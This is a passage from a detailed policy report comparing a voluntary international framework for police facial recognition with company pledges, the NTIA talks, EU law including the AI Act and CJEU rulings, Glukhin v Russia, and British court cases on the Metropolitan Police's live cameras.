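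The Framework's voluntary status cannot fully explain what happened in France either. Officers there reportedly misused the police records database even though its rules are binding and a person who misuses it can face prison and a fine of up to 300,000 euros. The police inspectorate had detected the practice by 2023, but its warning did not stop the searches.

Publicity worked faster in the case of BriefCam. Three days after the Disclose article, the gendarmerie told its units to suspend use of the software. From January 2024, BriefCam's owner, Canon, removed facial recognition from the versions it sold in France. For video software, CNIL recommended that the ministry disable facial recognition centrally and receive an automatic alert if anyone turned it back on or, ideally, buy a version without the function. The phones are a harder case because officers carry them on every patrol and need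 them for other work. The Framework has no general rule that a force must disable functions its officers may not lawfully use.

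## How do other voluntary proposals compare?

Technology companies, trade associations and public bodies have also proposed voluntary limits on police use of facial recognition. Some are stricter than the Framework. The World Economic Forum's earlier project for airports included outside inspectors, and Microsoft and Amazon don't let some police forces use their software to identify suspects.

### Who wrote the Framework?

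The Framework's four publishers wrote the principles themselves and met online every week between January 2021 and October 2022. The World Economic Forum names seven lead authors. Three worked for the Forum (one of them as a fellow from the French government), two for UNICRI, one for INTERPOL and one for the Netherlands Police. None worked for a company that sells the software, although large companies do pay membership fees to the Forum.

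The publishers also consulted 64 people from technology companies, governments, international organisations, civil society and universities. They held a workshop in February 2021, later allowed a month for comments on the draft principles, and then interviewed four experts. Ten organisations and experts commented on the draft.

Besides the lead authors and the pilot agencies, the publishers thank 49 contributors by name. About 30 worked for governments, police bodies, the European Union or the United Nations. Only a few came from technology suppliers, including Amazon, Sopra-Steria and Idemia. The list also includes researchers and policy groups such as the Future of Privacy Forum, but not the ACLU or the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

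Two of the Framework's four publishers are police bodies that search faces themselves, so "industry-convened" is a poor label for it. Its main conflict of interest is that users of the technology helped write their own rules. The police bodies' experience probably explains the detailed provisions on image quality and peer review. It may also explain why the text leaves so many limits to national law, but the published record can't confirm that.

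The publishers ran the project under the Chatham House Rule, which also makes the consultation hard to judge. They say they incorporated the ten sets of comments, but outsiders can't compare the comments with the final text. One contributor worked for the UN human rights office, which had backed calls for a moratorium. Readers can't tell from the list of contributors whether that person supported the final text or asked for changes that the publishers rejected.

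### Inspectors for airports, self-assessment for police

Industry played a much larger part in the Forum's earlier project, on systems that replace tickets and boarding passes. The first working group included Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Idemia, the Paris airport operator Groupe ADP and the French railway company SNCF, alongside politicians, academics and civil society organisations. The Forum's white paper of December 2020 describes an audit and a certificate that the Forum designed with AFNOR Certification, a French certification body.

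An airport that wanted the certificate would first assess itself. AFNOR's auditors would then read its documents, interview staff and visit the site on a date the airport didn't know in advance. The airport would have to correct any major failure before AFNOR issued the certificate. Auditors would return every year. If they found major non-compliance, AFNOR would withdraw the certificate, and the airport would have to stop advertising it and might have to tell its customers.

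The auditors would check how the airport managed its system but would not test the algorithm. The Forum explained that some basic questions were still open, such as what level of performance is acceptable and how to express fairness as a number. The airport would still have to define the false positive and false negative rates it expected before using the system, and later check them in operation. The police principles don't require a force to set expected error rates.

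The airport scheme had weaknesses too. Nobody had tested the audit when the Forum published it, and applicants would pay for their own certification, which could give an auditor a reason to be lenient. Narita International Airport in Japan tried only the questionnaire, which took six weeks. It then suggested that an outside audit was less necessary because its processes were already robust, but an outside audit exists to check that kind of self-assessment. Narita published its answers, whereas the publishers of the Framework did not reproduce those of the six police agencies in their pilot.

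The Framework asks police for an outside audit only "if possible". This is odd, because errors in police searches can do far more harm than errors at airports. Under the airport principles, passengers consent to the use of their faces and can choose another way to board. If the software fails to recognise them, they may lose time or, at worst, miss a flight. People whom the police wrongly identify are not asked for consent and may go to jail.

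Police work is harder to inspect, since auditors would need access to confidential investigations. The Forum also warned that the airport audit was not intended for tracking persons of interest, so police could not have adopted it unchanged. But in the same paper, the Forum suggested that others could adapt its method, including the audit, to other uses of facial recognition. A police version could, for example, let vetted auditors examine a random sample of closed cases.

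### Companies that turn police away

In June 2020, amid protests over the police killing of George Floyd, three large American companies restricted their facial recognition business within four days. IBM went first, telling Congress in a letter that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition or analysis software (IBM, 2020). It also opposed the use of any such technology, including other vendors', for mass surveillance or racial profiling. *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance* (Meyer, 2020) called this the boldest move yet by a big technology firm. However, the words "general purpose" left room for specialised products.

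Two days later, Amazon announced a one-year moratorium on police use of Rekognition, its image analysis service. Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future called it "nothing more than a public relations stunt", according to Fortune (2020). Greer predicted that Amazon would spend the year improving its algorithms and then lobby for industry-friendly regulation. The Associated Press reported that Amazon extended the moratorium in 2021 without saying why or for how long. It was still in the service terms that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, published in May 2026.

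Amazon's terms bar police departments from using Rekognition to compare faces in criminal investigations, except to help find or identify missing persons. They set no condition for ending this moratorium, so Amazon could lift it by changing the terms.

It is also unclear whom the moratorium covers, because the same terms include rules for "law enforcement agencies" that compare faces in criminal investigations. Under these rules, a trained person must examine the evidence independently before taking action that could affect someone's civil liberties. The agency must tell the public how it uses facial recognition. Sustained surveillance of a specific person requires an independent review, such as a court order, unless there is a threat of death or serious harm.

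These rules would have little purpose if the moratorium covered all such agencies. Perhaps Amazon doesn't count some of them as police departments, or is keeping the rules for when the moratorium ends. Computer Weekly asked whether the moratorium applied to federal agencies such as the FBI, but the answer remained unclear. A former employee, Charles Forrest, has alleged in a British lawsuit that Amazon broke its promise by selling Rekognition to UK law enforcement. Amazon denies this, according to Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. The terms don't provide for an outside auditor to check compliance.

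Microsoft says it has barred American police departments from using its face recognition service since 11 June 2020. In 2022 it also began requiring customers to apply for access and explain their intended use, while continuing to call for laws. An earlier version of Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* barred use by any police department in the United States. The April 2025 version refers only to state and local departments, so the ban appears not to cover federal agencies.

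Microsoft also prohibits police anywhere in the world from using its services for real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn or dashboard cameras, in uncontrolled settings. Biometric Update reported that the company turned down a Californian police department that wanted the technology for such cameras. The Framework would allow this use with authorisation.

Microsoft's code is also more precise about inferring age. Principle 2.7 bans it altogether, while Microsoft's code bans inferring a specific age but allows an age range.

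A customer that breaks Microsoft's code may lose access to the service, which is a more immediate penalty than any in the Framework. But the code binds only Microsoft's customers. The French officers who reportedly searched for faces by phone used a database with software from Cognitec, so Microsoft's rule on mobile cameras would not have applied to them. The large American companies limited their own part in police searches when they withdrew, but police can still buy the technology from rivals such as Idemia, NEC or Clearview.

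### Why privacy groups walked out in 2015

Several years before these company pledges, the US government tried to get industry and its critics to agree on a common code for commercial facial recognition. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, began the talks in February 2014. The aim was a "voluntary, enforceable code of conduct", according to The Intercept (2015).

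After 16 months and about a dozen meetings, all nine privacy advocates who had taken part throughout walked out. They came from organisations including the ACLU, EFF and the Consumer Federation of America. In a joint statement published by EFF (2015), they complained that industry participants could not agree on any concrete situation in which a company should need a person's permission. At a minimum, the advocates had wanted people to be able to walk down a public street without companies they had never heard of identifying them by name.

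Alvaro Bedoya, who directed a privacy centre at Georgetown University, told Computerworld that most leading companies already let customers choose whether to turn facial recognition on. By his account, the trade associations were defending a weaker standard than their own members followed. Grant (2015), in *Statement by Susan Grant on the Decision to Withdraw*, argued that companies had no incentive to agree to anything that might constrain their business. If the talks failed, they could carry on as before.

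The talks continued without the nine advocates and ended on 15 June 2016, when a group of participants reached consensus on a document, according to NTIA's *Privacy Multistakeholder Process*. NTIA's *Agenda* (2016) shows that two trade associations presented the draft that day: NetChoice, which represents internet companies, and the International Biometrics + Identity Association.

NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use* mostly "encouraged" companies to take steps such as posting a notice where they used the technology. Companies could decide how to implement each guideline. The document did not apply to police, or even to shops looking for shoplifters.

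ID Tech Wire reported that the biometrics association backed the result and said the technology's benefits came with a responsibility to users. But the Consumer Federation of America's *Statement on NTIA Privacy Best Practice Recommendations for Commercial Facial Recognition Use* (2016) said the recommendations did not deserve to be called "best practices" and gave individuals "no real protection".

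These talks concerned companies, so they are only indirect evidence about rules for police. But they illustrate a problem with seeking consensus when one side is content to have no rules. That side can reject every strict proposal, so the other can only accept a weak text or leave.

The Framework's publishers avoided this deadlock by making the decisions themselves, so neither software companies nor privacy groups could veto a principle. The American process was more open because NTIA published agendas, drafts and statements from both trade associations and critics. Readers can still find out who objected.

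### Official guidelines and a model law

In October 2016, after Bedoya had left the talks, his centre at Georgetown published a study of facial recognition in American policing, together with a model law. The study recommended that police search driving-licence photographs only when investigating serious offences and with a court order based on probable cause. Police should use live facial recognition only in life-threatening emergencies, also with a court order. The Framework leaves legislators to decide which crimes justify a search, while the Georgetown proposal includes a rule they can adopt or amend.

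The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, has a binding data protection treaty. In January 2021, the treaty's committee issued non-binding guidelines that would allow police to use live facial recognition covertly only if this were strictly necessary and proportionate to prevent "imminent and substantial" risks to public security. Police would have to document those risks in advance. This test is stricter than Principle 2.6, which lets police authorise live use themselves if they don't have time to ask an independent authority.

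Police organisations have been less specific. In 2019 the International Association of Chiefs of Police helped publish a catalogue of uses for facial recognition, which advised forces to inform the public and set their own conditions of use. In 2023 UNICRI and INTERPOL followed the Framework with a toolkit on all kinds of AI in policing. It includes one questionnaire about whether a force is ready to use AI and another about the risks of a particular system. The toolkit can help a force that also uses AI to translate documents or analyse phone data, but it does not replace specific rules on face searches.

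The table compares the main proposals that cover police.

| Proposal | Crime threshold | Judicial approval | Live use | Outside audit | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Framework | National law or policy should list the crimes | Not required | Independent authorisation, or notice within 24 hours if urgent | "If possible" | None |
| Microsoft's code | None; US state and local police may not use the service | Not required | Barred on mobile cameras in uncontrolled settings | Not required | Possible loss of service |
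| Amazon's terms | None; police departments barred, except for missing persons | A court order is one option for sustained surveillance | No separate rule | Not required | Breach of contract |
| Council of Europe guidelines | National law should set criteria for watchlists, such as suspicion of severe offences | Left to national law | Covert use only against imminent and substantial risks | Recommends independent certification | None of their own |
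| Georgetown proposal | Serious offences for searches of licence photographs | Required for licence photographs and live use | Life-threatening emergencies only | Internal audits | Enforceable only if enacted |

Georgetown's strict rules bind no one until a legislature adopts them, while a company can impose its own rules on customers immediately. A police force that wants strong protection now could combine several proposals, for example by following the Framework's detailed procedures and adopting Georgetown's limits on live use and on the crimes for which police may use facial recognition.

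### The case for voluntary rules

Voluntary limits can arrive quickly. Microsoft and Amazon changed their policies within weeks of Floyd's death. The Framework took longer, but its first draft appeared less than a year after the Forum started work on policing. By contrast, the U.S. Congress had not passed any of the bills to regulate the technology by November 2022, when the revised Framework came out.

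Experts can also write rules that legislators might not think of. The Framework's lead authors included an INTERPOL face examiner and the Netherlands Police's lead biometric specialist, and NIST officials contributed. A general privacy law is unlikely to bar examiners from basing a conclusion on an image in which software has turned the suspect's head. Technical guidance is also easier to revise than a statute when the software changes. Legislators can still use such expertise, and the publishers hope they will.

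The best argument for the Framework may be that it could reach police forces in places where no law deals specifically with facial recognition. When the World Economic Forum and its partners released the revised text, INTERPOL promised to support its implementation through its network of 195 member countries. A force with no other guidance would at least have a procedure for checking matches and a list of records to publish. But a government that doesn't want to restrain its police has little reason to adopt the Framework's strictest rules.

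The Forum said in 2022 that others were already adopting the Framework, but it didn't name them or say which provisions they had chosen. The International Organization for Standardization was also developing a standard for biometric systems to support the EU's planned AI Act, and some of the Framework's recommendations were due to appear in it. A police force could require a vendor to follow such a standard by writing it into their contract. But the standard was for providers of biometric systems, so it would not by itself control what a detective does with a match.

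## What does European law require?

Police in the EU can opt out of the Framework, but they must follow two EU laws when they use facial recognition. Directive 2016/680, which covers data protection in policing, has governed their use of personal data since May 2018. The AI Act of 2024 adds specific rules on face searches. It already bans most live facial recognition by police, but its rules on post-event searches, the Framework's main subject, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

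### The "strictly necessary" test

Article 10 of the directive gives special protection to biometric data, such as fingerprints and face images used to identify people. eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics* explains that police may process such data only if the processing is strictly necessary, has appropriate safeguards, and is authorised by EU or national law. The campaign network EDRi takes "strictly necessary" to mean that no less intrusive method would work as well.

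The World Economic Forum and its partners ask for something similar in Principle 1.3, but a police force can decide for itself whether it has met that principle, whereas a court can overrule the force under the directive. Police who put 10,000 museum visitors into a searchable database might have to explain to a judge why an officer couldn't have watched the footage instead.

The EU Court of Justice applied the test in March 2026, in a case about how police fill their databases. Paris police had detained a climate activist, whom the court calls HW, at a demonstration in May 2020. He refused to let them take his fingerprints and photograph. A criminal court later acquitted him of organising the demonstration without notice but fined him 300 euros for the refusal, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026).

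In Case C-371/24, the Court of Justice of the EU held that reasonable suspicion alone doesn't make it strictly necessary to collect a person's biometric data (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment*, 2026). Police must assess each case, considering factors such as the seriousness of the offence and the person's criminal record. They must also give clear reasons, which can be brief, so that a suspect can judge whether a challenge is worthwhile. A later court hearing doesn't make up for missing reasons.

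A country may still punish people who refuse, even if it never prosecutes them for the original offence, but the collection must have been strictly necessary and the penalty proportionate. In its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-371/24* (2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union stressed that it does not decide the dispute itself, so the Paris Court of Appeal must determine whether French police collect the data automatically. EDRi's claim that the judges condemned French practice therefore goes further than the ruling, although a system that required police to photograph every suspect would clearly fail the strict necessity test.

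The case concerned taking photographs, but it is also relevant to searching them. Police search reference databases filled with mugshots, and a mugshot they had no right to take lacks the legal basis that Principle 6 requires. A face search also processes biometric data, so courts are likely to apply the same test to it.

The court has been more lenient about how long police keep the data. In November 2025 it ruled on a complaint by a former Czech deputy minister convicted of misconduct in office (MediaLaws, *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)*). It held that national law doesn't have to set a maximum storage period, provided police regularly review whether they still need the data. Biometric Update's *EU police can store biometrics with no time limit* reports the outcome as a win for the police. EU law therefore leaves the length of storage largely to national rules, as the Framework does.

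### What the regulators advise

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, published its final guidelines on police facial recognition in May 2023. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the board's members enforce the directive. The board advised police to use the technology only in strict compliance with the directive, and repeated its call for a ban on some uses, including inferring people's emotions from their faces (EDPB (2023)).

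The board also assessed some hypothetical cases. It considered automated border control and the identification of abducted children compatible with EU law. According to Biometric Update's *EU data watchdog publishes guidelines on facial recognition in policing*, the board found it disproportionate to build a database from pictures scraped off the internet or to use facial recognition to investigate a riot.

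In the Framework's own riot scenario, police look for only one recorded attacker, so it conflicts less with the riot example than it seems to. A search for everyone who was near a riot would affect many more people who had done nothing wrong.

A common argument for using social media pictures is that the directive allows police to process sensitive data that a person has manifestly made public. The board's view in the guidelines is that someone who posts a photograph has published the picture but not the biometric template that software can extract from it.

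### The ban on live use

Article 5 of the AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in publicly accessible places, with three exceptions. SpringLex, a website that reproduces the Act, has the recital (an explanatory paragraph) that summarises them, and Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy, gives the wording of the last two. Police may use live facial recognition, where strictly necessary:

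1. to search for missing persons and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
2. to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
3. to locate or identify a person suspected of an offence listed in the Act's Annex II, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.

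Annex II lists 16 offences, including terrorism, murder, rape, drug trafficking and armed robbery. Principle 2.4 of the Framework leaves such a list to each country. The publishers' example of a search for a terrorist on the run after an attack would probably qualify under the third exception, but a search for the cash-machine thief would not, because ordinary theft and fraud aren't on the list.

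Each member state decides whether to allow the exceptions. Unless it passes a law allowing them, police there are subject to the full ban.

Even with a national law, police must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and normally register the system in an EU database. They may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and must limit when, where and on whom they use it. These limits also appear in recital 34, which the German consultancy DATUREX reproduces.

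Each use needs "express and specific authorisation" (European Commission, *Recital 35*) from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. A general permit for a year of deployments would not be enough. In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation but must request it within 24 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, according to the text published by Prighter, a compliance company. They don't have to delete material lawfully acquired under another law (Mishcon de Reya), so they could presumably keep ordinary camera recordings of the same street. The Framework's 24-hour rule, by comparison, only requires police to notify the authority.

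The AI Act regulates post-event searches much less strictly than live ones. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) discusses the boundary between the two. The Act counts a search as live if there is no "significant delay", even if there are short pauses, but it doesn't specify how many minutes or hours are significant.

### Which countries allow live use?

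Sweden's government has drafted legislation to let its police use live facial recognition within the Act's exceptions. The Swedish Police Authority took part in the Framework's pilot, so it has already had to consider how it would authorise such searches. Italy has begun using the technology live.

Neither the ban on live police use nor the authorisation rule for post-event searches binds Denmark. The ban rests on the EU treaty's data protection article, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, and Denmark has an opt-out from rules made on that basis for police work. Ireland has a more limited opt-out. The Act also excludes AI systems that a state uses exclusively for national security.

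Governments that wanted more freedom for their police helped shape these rules. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports on an investigation that traced the loopholes and national security exemptions to a campaign by several member states, led by France. Member states also decide whether to use the exceptions, so protection from live searches can differ considerably between neighbouring countries.

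### Scraped photographs

The Act also bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of face images from the internet or security camera footage, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introduction to the law. Principle 6.3 leaves open which country's law decides whether the scraping was lawful. The Act settles this, because a company that sells such a system in the EU can't defend itself by showing that its scraping was lawful in its home country.

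The ban covers systems that build or enlarge a database, so it is less clear whether it applies to police who search a finished one. If the company's search tool and scraper are parts of one system, police who use the tool are arguably using a banned system. If they are separate, only the directive may apply to the police. Sweden's regulator fined the police there for using Clearview in 2021, before the AI Act became law. Principle 6.3 is clearer about searches because it directs police not to use the database.

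The police would argue that the museum database isn't untargeted scraping, even though the ban also mentions camera footage, because the footage came from one building and served one investigation. Recital 95 supports this argument because, according to DATUREX, it calls for post-event searches to be targeted by person, place and time, and to use a closed set of lawfully acquired footage. The museum search appears to meet these conditions, but a search across every camera in a city would not.

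### The cash-machine search under the post-event rules

The main rule for post-event searches is Article 26(10), set out in the European Commission's *Article 26*. When police search for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence, they must request authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, either beforehand or within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

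The Commission's summary of the article slightly overstates this requirement by saying that police must "obtain" authorisation within 48 hours. The binding text requires them only to request it by then, and the authority may take longer to answer. The authority's decision must be binding and open to review by a court. The text doesn't require an administrative authority to be independent, although it does for live use.

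Police don't need authorisation for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", provided that they rely on objective, checkable facts directly linked to the crime. In the cash-machine fraud, for example, the police have a picture of an unidentified man making the withdrawal, and bank records show that the money came from someone else's account. Comparing his face with their mugshots would be a first identification, so they could do it without authorisation.

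The search still falls under the Act even though the camera was close to the thief. Remote identification takes place only "typically" at a distance, and the thief plays no active part in it. Small changes to the case can bring back the need for authorisation:

| Search | Authorisation under Article 26(10)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The unknown thief's picture against the mugshot database | No | First identification, based on footage of the offence |
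| The same search a year later, after new mugshots have arrived | Probably not | Police still have no suspect |
| The same search after an informant has named a man | Unclear | Police have a potential suspect but haven't identified the thief |
| The identified suspect's mugshot against footage from a railway station | Yes | Police are now looking for a known suspect |
| The face of a customer waiting behind the thief, to find a witness | No | The authorisation rule covers only suspects and convicted people |

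The museum search would need authorisation because the police already suspect a particular man. But police often use facial recognition because they don't know who committed a crime, so the exemption probably covers a large share of everyday searches. It has no minimum level of seriousness, so a picture of a shoplifter would qualify.

The exemption removes only the need for authorisation, so the cash-machine search would still have to be strictly necessary for investigating a specific offence. Police must record each use in the case file, show the record to regulators on request and submit annual reports. They may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based solely on the software's output. But like the leads-only policies in the United States, the Act doesn't specify how good the other evidence must be.

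### Two people must check, unless the law excuses the police

Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In the cash-machine case, two people would have to agree on the match before detectives questioned the man.

But the European Commission's *Article 14* exempts police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A parliament could therefore exempt its police even outside emergencies, whereas the Framework lets police skip expert review only in urgent live use.

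The two-person check is also less demanding than the Dutch procedure, in which two more experts review the first examiner's match. Under a recital reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, one of the two people may be the person who operates the system. That could be the officer who ran the search, and nothing requires the other person to work without knowing the officer's conclusion.

### Minor offences and peaceful protest

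Police can also use the cash-machine method on a protester. They need only a photograph of someone committing a minor offence, such as demonstrating without notice. The European Court of Human Rights ruled on such a case in *Glukhin v Russia* on 4 July 2023. The court is separate from the EU and applies the European Convention on Human Rights. Russia left the Convention in September 2022, but the court could still judge events from before then.

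In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of a protester who was facing prison. The figure held a banner about the case. Police found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram, identified him, and arrested him in the underground a few days later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for holding a solo demonstration using a "quickly (de)assembled object" without notifying the authorities.

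Glukhin said that police had used facial recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him through the underground's cameras. He couldn't prove this because Russian law didn't require police to record such searches or let him see any records. The government did not explicitly deny his account, and in those circumstances the judges accepted it. Rejecting it would have let the police benefit from the lack of records.

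The court unanimously found violations of Glukhin's rights to private life and freedom of expression. It doubted that Russian law was precise enough, since it hardly limited when police could use the technology or against whom. It also called for detailed rules and strong safeguards, especially for live use. But it ruled against Russia because the searches were not necessary in a democratic society, given that Glukhin had protested peacefully, endangered nobody and committed only a minor offence.

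The judges accepted that police need modern techniques to fight crime and didn't rule out facial recognition in general, so the judgment doesn't settle how serious an offence has to be to justify its use. But it shows that the Convention can forbid a search that the AI Act would exempt from authorisation. If police in an EU country had identified Glukhin from the Telegram pictures, they could have claimed the exemption for the first identification of a potential suspect based on verifiable facts.

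A law that Hungary's parliament passed in March 2025 raises the same problem. It allowed the authorities to ban Pride marches and use facial recognition to identify people who attended anyway, an offence punishable by a fine. Attending a banned march isn't one of the 16 offences in Annex II, so police could not lawfully identify marchers live. They could try to avoid this restriction by photographing the crowd and searching a database later. The Act's authorisation rule might not stop them, but the directive's strict necessity test and the *Glukhin* judgment give marchers good grounds to challenge the searches.

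### When do the rules apply?

The bans on live use and scraping have applied since 2 February 2025. The post-event rules were due to follow on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, took effect. This amending law postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include remote biometric identification. The two-person check is in Section 2 and the authorisation rule is in Section 3, so both were delayed. The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

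Many police forces may have even longer to comply. If a system was on the market before the new date, the obligations apply only once its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Under recital 39 of the amending law, the relevant date is when the first unit of a model went on sale, so a force that bought an unchanged 2027 model in 2029 could apparently also wait until August 2030.

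This gives police forces a reason to keep old software. Under Principle 4.6, they should upgrade regularly, and the British tests showed why. But in the EU, a major upgrade after December 2027 could make the authorisation rule apply to them sooner. A member state could remove this incentive by adopting its own authorisation rule now, because the Act allows stricter national laws on post-event searches.

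Until the new rules apply, the directive and national law govern the cash-machine search. This may make little difference for an unknown thief, since the search for him would fall under the exemption anyway. It makes more difference for the man in the museum case, because the search for him wouldn't need the approval that the Act will eventually require.

### How do the Framework's principles compare?

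EU law turns several of the Framework's principles into duties. Police need a legal basis and a strictly necessary purpose, which covers much of Principles 1, 2 and 6. The directive provides for independent regulators and a right to go to court, as Principles 1.4 and 1.6 recommend. Live use requires binding authorisation, which is stricter than the procedure in Principle 2.6. The future high-risk rules also bar public authorities from using unregistered systems and require police to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. For face searches, these logs must identify the people who checked the results.

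The AI Act's requirements on accuracy and bias are closer to the Forum's proposals than its binding status suggests. The Act will require vendors to examine their data for possible biases and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Like Principle 5, it sets no maximum error rate for any demographic group.

Much of the Framework's practical advice has no close equivalent in EU law. The Act requires suitable input data and competent staff, but it doesn't prohibit an examiner from comparing candidates with a picture that software has edited to remove a mask. It also has no equivalent of Principle 8.5, on testing how well examiners recognise faces. A European police force could use the Framework to fill in these details.

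The Framework is also stricter on face analysis. Principle 2.7 bars police from using it to infer emotion, age, sex or health. The AI Act bans emotion recognition only at work and in education. Its ban on sorting people by their biometric data covers characteristics such as race, political opinions and sexual orientation. *Article 5* exempts the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired images from that ban. Police software that guesses whether a passer-by is nervous would break the Framework's rule, but not necessarily the Act's bans.

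The Framework also gives the public more information than EU law does. Police must send their annual reports under Article 26 to regulators, and they register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Under Principle 9, forces should publish their vendor, software version and number of searches. Principle 3.5 adds a specific notice for people who became part of a case after the software proposed them as candidates. EU law gives people general rights to information about their data, but member states may restrict those rights to protect investigations.

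The Framework and the AI Act also differ on street checks. The Framework requires an officer who runs a face search by phone to have authorisation or notify an independent authority. Recital 33 of the AI Act preserves the power of police to identify someone who is present at an identity check and can't or won't prove who they are, without prior authorisation under the Act. The officer would still need a basis in national law. French officers had no such basis when they reportedly searched for faces during ordinary identity checks.

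The Act sets large fines for companies, but a police force that breaks EU law may also face less, because each member state decides how far its regulators may fine public authorities. A state could rule out fines for its police. Enforcement would then depend on regulators' other powers and on cases brought by people such as HW.

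## What limits apply in Britain?

The EU's AI Act doesn't bind British police, and no British statute deals specifically with facial recognition. Police in London can therefore use live cameras on a shopping street to look for someone wanted for voyeurism, which isn't among the Act's 16 offences. They rely on what Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) calls a "patchwork" of general laws, and each force sets its own policy on whatever those laws don't cover.

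The common law gives officers a general power to prevent and detect crime, which police treat as their authority for using the cameras. Data protection law restricts how they use facial data. Britain enacted the EU's policing directive before leaving the EU, and police must still show that processing biometric data is strictly necessary. The Equality Act 2010 requires public bodies to consider how their decisions affect people of different races, sexes and ages. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, people can rely on the European Convention on Human Rights in British courts.

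Few people defend this arrangement. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism and State Threat Legislation wrote in *Response to Biometrics Consultation 2025/6* (2026) that it gives neither the police nor the public enough confidence.

### When does a police policy count as law?

Under the Convention, police may interfere with private life only "in accordance with the law". A force's published policy, rather than an Act of Parliament, can supply the necessary detail if people can find it and foresee how police will apply it, and if it protects them against arbitrary decisions. The outcome of both leading British cases depended on how precise such a policy must be.

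Ed Bridges brought the first case, against South Wales Police. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour because the force had too few constraints on where it could use live facial recognition and whom it could put on a watchlist, according to *Responding to live facial recognition judgment* by Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group that campaigns against the technology. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether its software was biased by race or sex. But the court did not require Parliament to legislate, so a force could respond to the main criticism by writing better rules.

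The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, adopted a revised facial recognition policy on 11 September 2024. Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo challenged it in the High Court and lost on 21 April 2026.

Thompson is a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that supports young people affected by violence. In February 2024 a live system near London Bridge matched him to a picture of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court's press summary of *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). William Page of Birmingham Law School explains on the legal blog Inforrm that the brother was on bail, suspected of seriously injuring Thompson. The software had therefore led police to treat an alleged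 victim as the suspect. The Framework would have let the officers ask Thompson who he was, but not arrest him on the match alone.

Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, avoids protests and public events where police use the cameras. She and Thompson argued that the policy still gave officers too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for.

The policy allows live facial recognition in three situations:

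1. at crime hotspots and places where missing people are likely to be;
2. to protect major events and critical infrastructure;
3. where specific intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be present.

The policy lists five categories of people whom police may put on a watchlist for crime hotspots, each linked to types of offence or court orders. To find the hotspots, the Met lays a grid of hexagons over London and scores each one using three years of crime data. A hexagon counts as a hotspot if its crime rate is in the top 25 percent for the local police command.

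The claimants objected that the Met also relies on "operational experience" to choose hotspots. The judges replied that the phrase meant the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, applied alongside crime data. They called the system "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer. The policy also requires senior authorisation and a proportionality assessment for every deployment, including its possible effect on lawful protest. The court considered that these rules corrected the faults that had caused South Wales Police to lose its case.

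The hotspot rule may well be clear, as the judges found, but it restricts the police little. Because it compares each hexagon with others in the same command, even a safe part of London will have hotspots. If crime halved everywhere, the same places would still qualify. The court did not consider this sort of breadth decisive, because even a wide power can be lawful if clear rules govern its use.

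After this case, a British force could also argue that a precise enough policy meets the Framework's requirement of a basis in law. But the police wrote the policy and can revise it without a vote in Parliament.

### What the High Court left open

The claimants did not dispute that police have the power to use live facial recognition, or argue that the policy was disproportionate. The court therefore did not have to decide whether police should search a crowd for every type of offender on their list. Russia lost *Glukhin* on necessity, so a claimant in Britain who argued that the searches were unnecessary might do better.

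Discrimination also received little attention. The claimants suggested that the cameras might disproportionately affect ethnic minorities but did not bring a separate claim under the Equality Act, a ground on which Bridges had won. Under the Met's policy, authorising officers "should consider" the effect on protected groups. Page doubts that this would prevent a racially discriminatory choice of locations.

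The claimants also pointed to two watchlists of identical size as a sign that police had reused one at a different location. The court accepted that this might have happened, but it was reviewing the written policy, not how officers applied it. The difference between policy and practice matters to people on a watchlist because the Met says it builds a new list for each deployment and deletes it afterwards.

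The judges also did not decide how the policy would apply to permanent cameras, calling the question speculative. The Met had finished a six-month pilot of cameras on lampposts only weeks earlier. The case concerned only the revised policy, so it did not test the rules in force when officers stopped Thompson, more than six months before the revision.

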